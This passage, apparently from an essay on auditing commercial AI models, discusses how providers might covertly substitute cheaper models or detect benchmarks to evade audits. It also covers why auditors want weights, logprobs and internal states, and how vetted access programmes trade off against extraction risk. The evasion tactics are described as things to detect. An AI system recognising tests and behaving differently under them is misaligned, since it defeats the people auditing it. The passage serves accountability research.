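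Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider how a dishonest provider could avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising a well-known benchmark and answering it with the expensive one. They found that these tactics, and subtle changes such as mild compression of the model, are hard to detect with text-only tests, and that logprobs give stronger evidence where an API returns them.

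### What auditors need

Someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may need more access than any public API has offered. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries will miss problems. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients to search for harmful inputs, study the model's internal state, and train the model further to see which abilities its safety training has merely hidden. They also ask for documents about how the developer built and tested the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examine what access outside researchers need and how a provider could grant it without releasing the weights.

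Researchers have found signs of a harmful reply in the internal state of open models, but outsiders could not use Claude's API to look for those signs. Outside testers also cannot use the public API to repeat Anthropic's own prefill tests on Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic makes one exception for researchers, who can request continued use of retired models, including Claude Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, through its External Researcher Access Program. This helps them repeat old experiments. It may also let them keep using prefill, which Anthropic says its earlier models still accept. But Anthropic's release notes describe the programme only as access to retired models, and mention no additional outputs such as logprobs or internal states.

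Providers object to giving auditors more data because extractors want the same data. An auditor who maps the last layer's subspace to recognise a model has carried out the extraction attack. Finlayson and colleagues think the benefits outweigh the harm, because customers gain a way to hold the provider to account. Their argument is fairly convincing for the last layer, which is of little use to a competitor. It is weaker for the logprobs themselves, which can help a competitor distil the model, and weaker still for full reasoning text.

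A provider could avoid much of this conflict by giving more access only to users it has verified. Casper and colleagues recommend technical, physical and legal safeguards, and an auditor working under contract on the provider's own computers poses much less risk than an anonymous user. Anthropic already does something similar by offering Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as the publicly available Fable 5.2, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

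But vetted access can't replace every use of public logprobs. An auditor with a special account learns how the model behind that account behaves, but has to trust the provider to give ordinary customers the same model. To check, the auditor has to query the public API like anyone else.
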